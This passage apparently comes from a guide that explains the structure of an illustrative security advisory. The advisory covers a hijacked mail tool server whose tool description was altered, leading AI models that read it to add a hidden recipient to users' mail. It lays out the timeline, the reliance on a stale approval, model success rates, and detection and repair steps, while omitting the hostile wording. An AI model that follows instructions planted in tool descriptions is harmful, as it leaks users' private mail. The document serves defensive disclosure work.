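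>
> **Timeline (UTC)**
>
> - 2 March, 09:00: last clean copy before the change
> - 3 March, 14:00: first saved copy of the hostile text
> - 9 March, 08:00: last saved copy of the hostile text
> - 9 March, 11:00: a customer reports an unknown recipient to Example Mail
> - 9 March, 20:00: first clean copy after the repair
> - 10 March: Example Mail informs Example Software
> - 16 March: Example Software releases 4.7.0 and this advisory
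>
> **Credit:** A customer who asked not to be named reported the unknown recipient. The security group at Example University measured the success rates.

Example Software publishes the advisory because it has the saved tool lists and the only product readers can update. The title therefore names the company's host first, then the tool and the dates, so that readers can tell from a list of headlines whether the problem affects them. The summary is written for people who read no further, so it explains how mail may have leaked and warns that updating is not enough.

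The affected items have to combine a version range with an address and a period, because neither alone identifies everyone at risk. Someone with a vulnerable copy of Example Desk who never used Example Mail has lost nothing this time, but still needs the update. The search covers the wider period because checking almost two extra days of mail takes little effort, while missing a stolen message can do great harm. Customers of the US server don't need to search because it is listed as unaffected.

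The conditions include test results for each model instead of a list of affected models. They also include the approval setting because it determines whether anyone could have seen the extra recipient.

CWE-367 covers the mistake Example Software can fix, which is relying on an old approval. The stolen password explains how the attacker reached the mail server, but a host developer can't fix that. The ATLAS label shows that the hostile change was in the text. The advisory omits the ATLAS label for rug pulls because this attacker hijacked an honest server instead of using a server to build trust.

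Administrators might see a medium score and wait, although mail may already have leaked. The score rates the flaw in general and doesn't account for what a particular assistant sent in March, so the advisory also tells administrators to check the log today.

Detection starts with the mail log because it records the result of the attack and works for people whose host saved no history. The advisory includes the hash of the genuine description but omits the hostile wording. The real notice would print all 64 characters of the hash, and each CVSS vector as a single string.

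The steps for users come before the update because someone may need to replace a leaked password within the hour. Closing old conversations matters because the hostile description may still be in their context. The administrators' entry has the same five parts as the Langflow one. Under the lasting fix, the warning about new prompts keeps users from mistaking the prompts for an attack, and the test server lets users confirm that the protection works.

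The timeline lists what the saved copies prove separately from what people did, so that others can check the dates against their own logs. The credit names who measured the rates, so readers know whom to ask about the test.

If Example Mail's operator had been the attacker, users would need to disconnect the server permanently and cancel its access at their mail provider. If Example Desk had prompted users to approve the change and they had accepted it, there would be no faulty host version to list. The advisory would then rely on the address, the dates and the log search, and a registry or the mail server's operator would be the better publisher.
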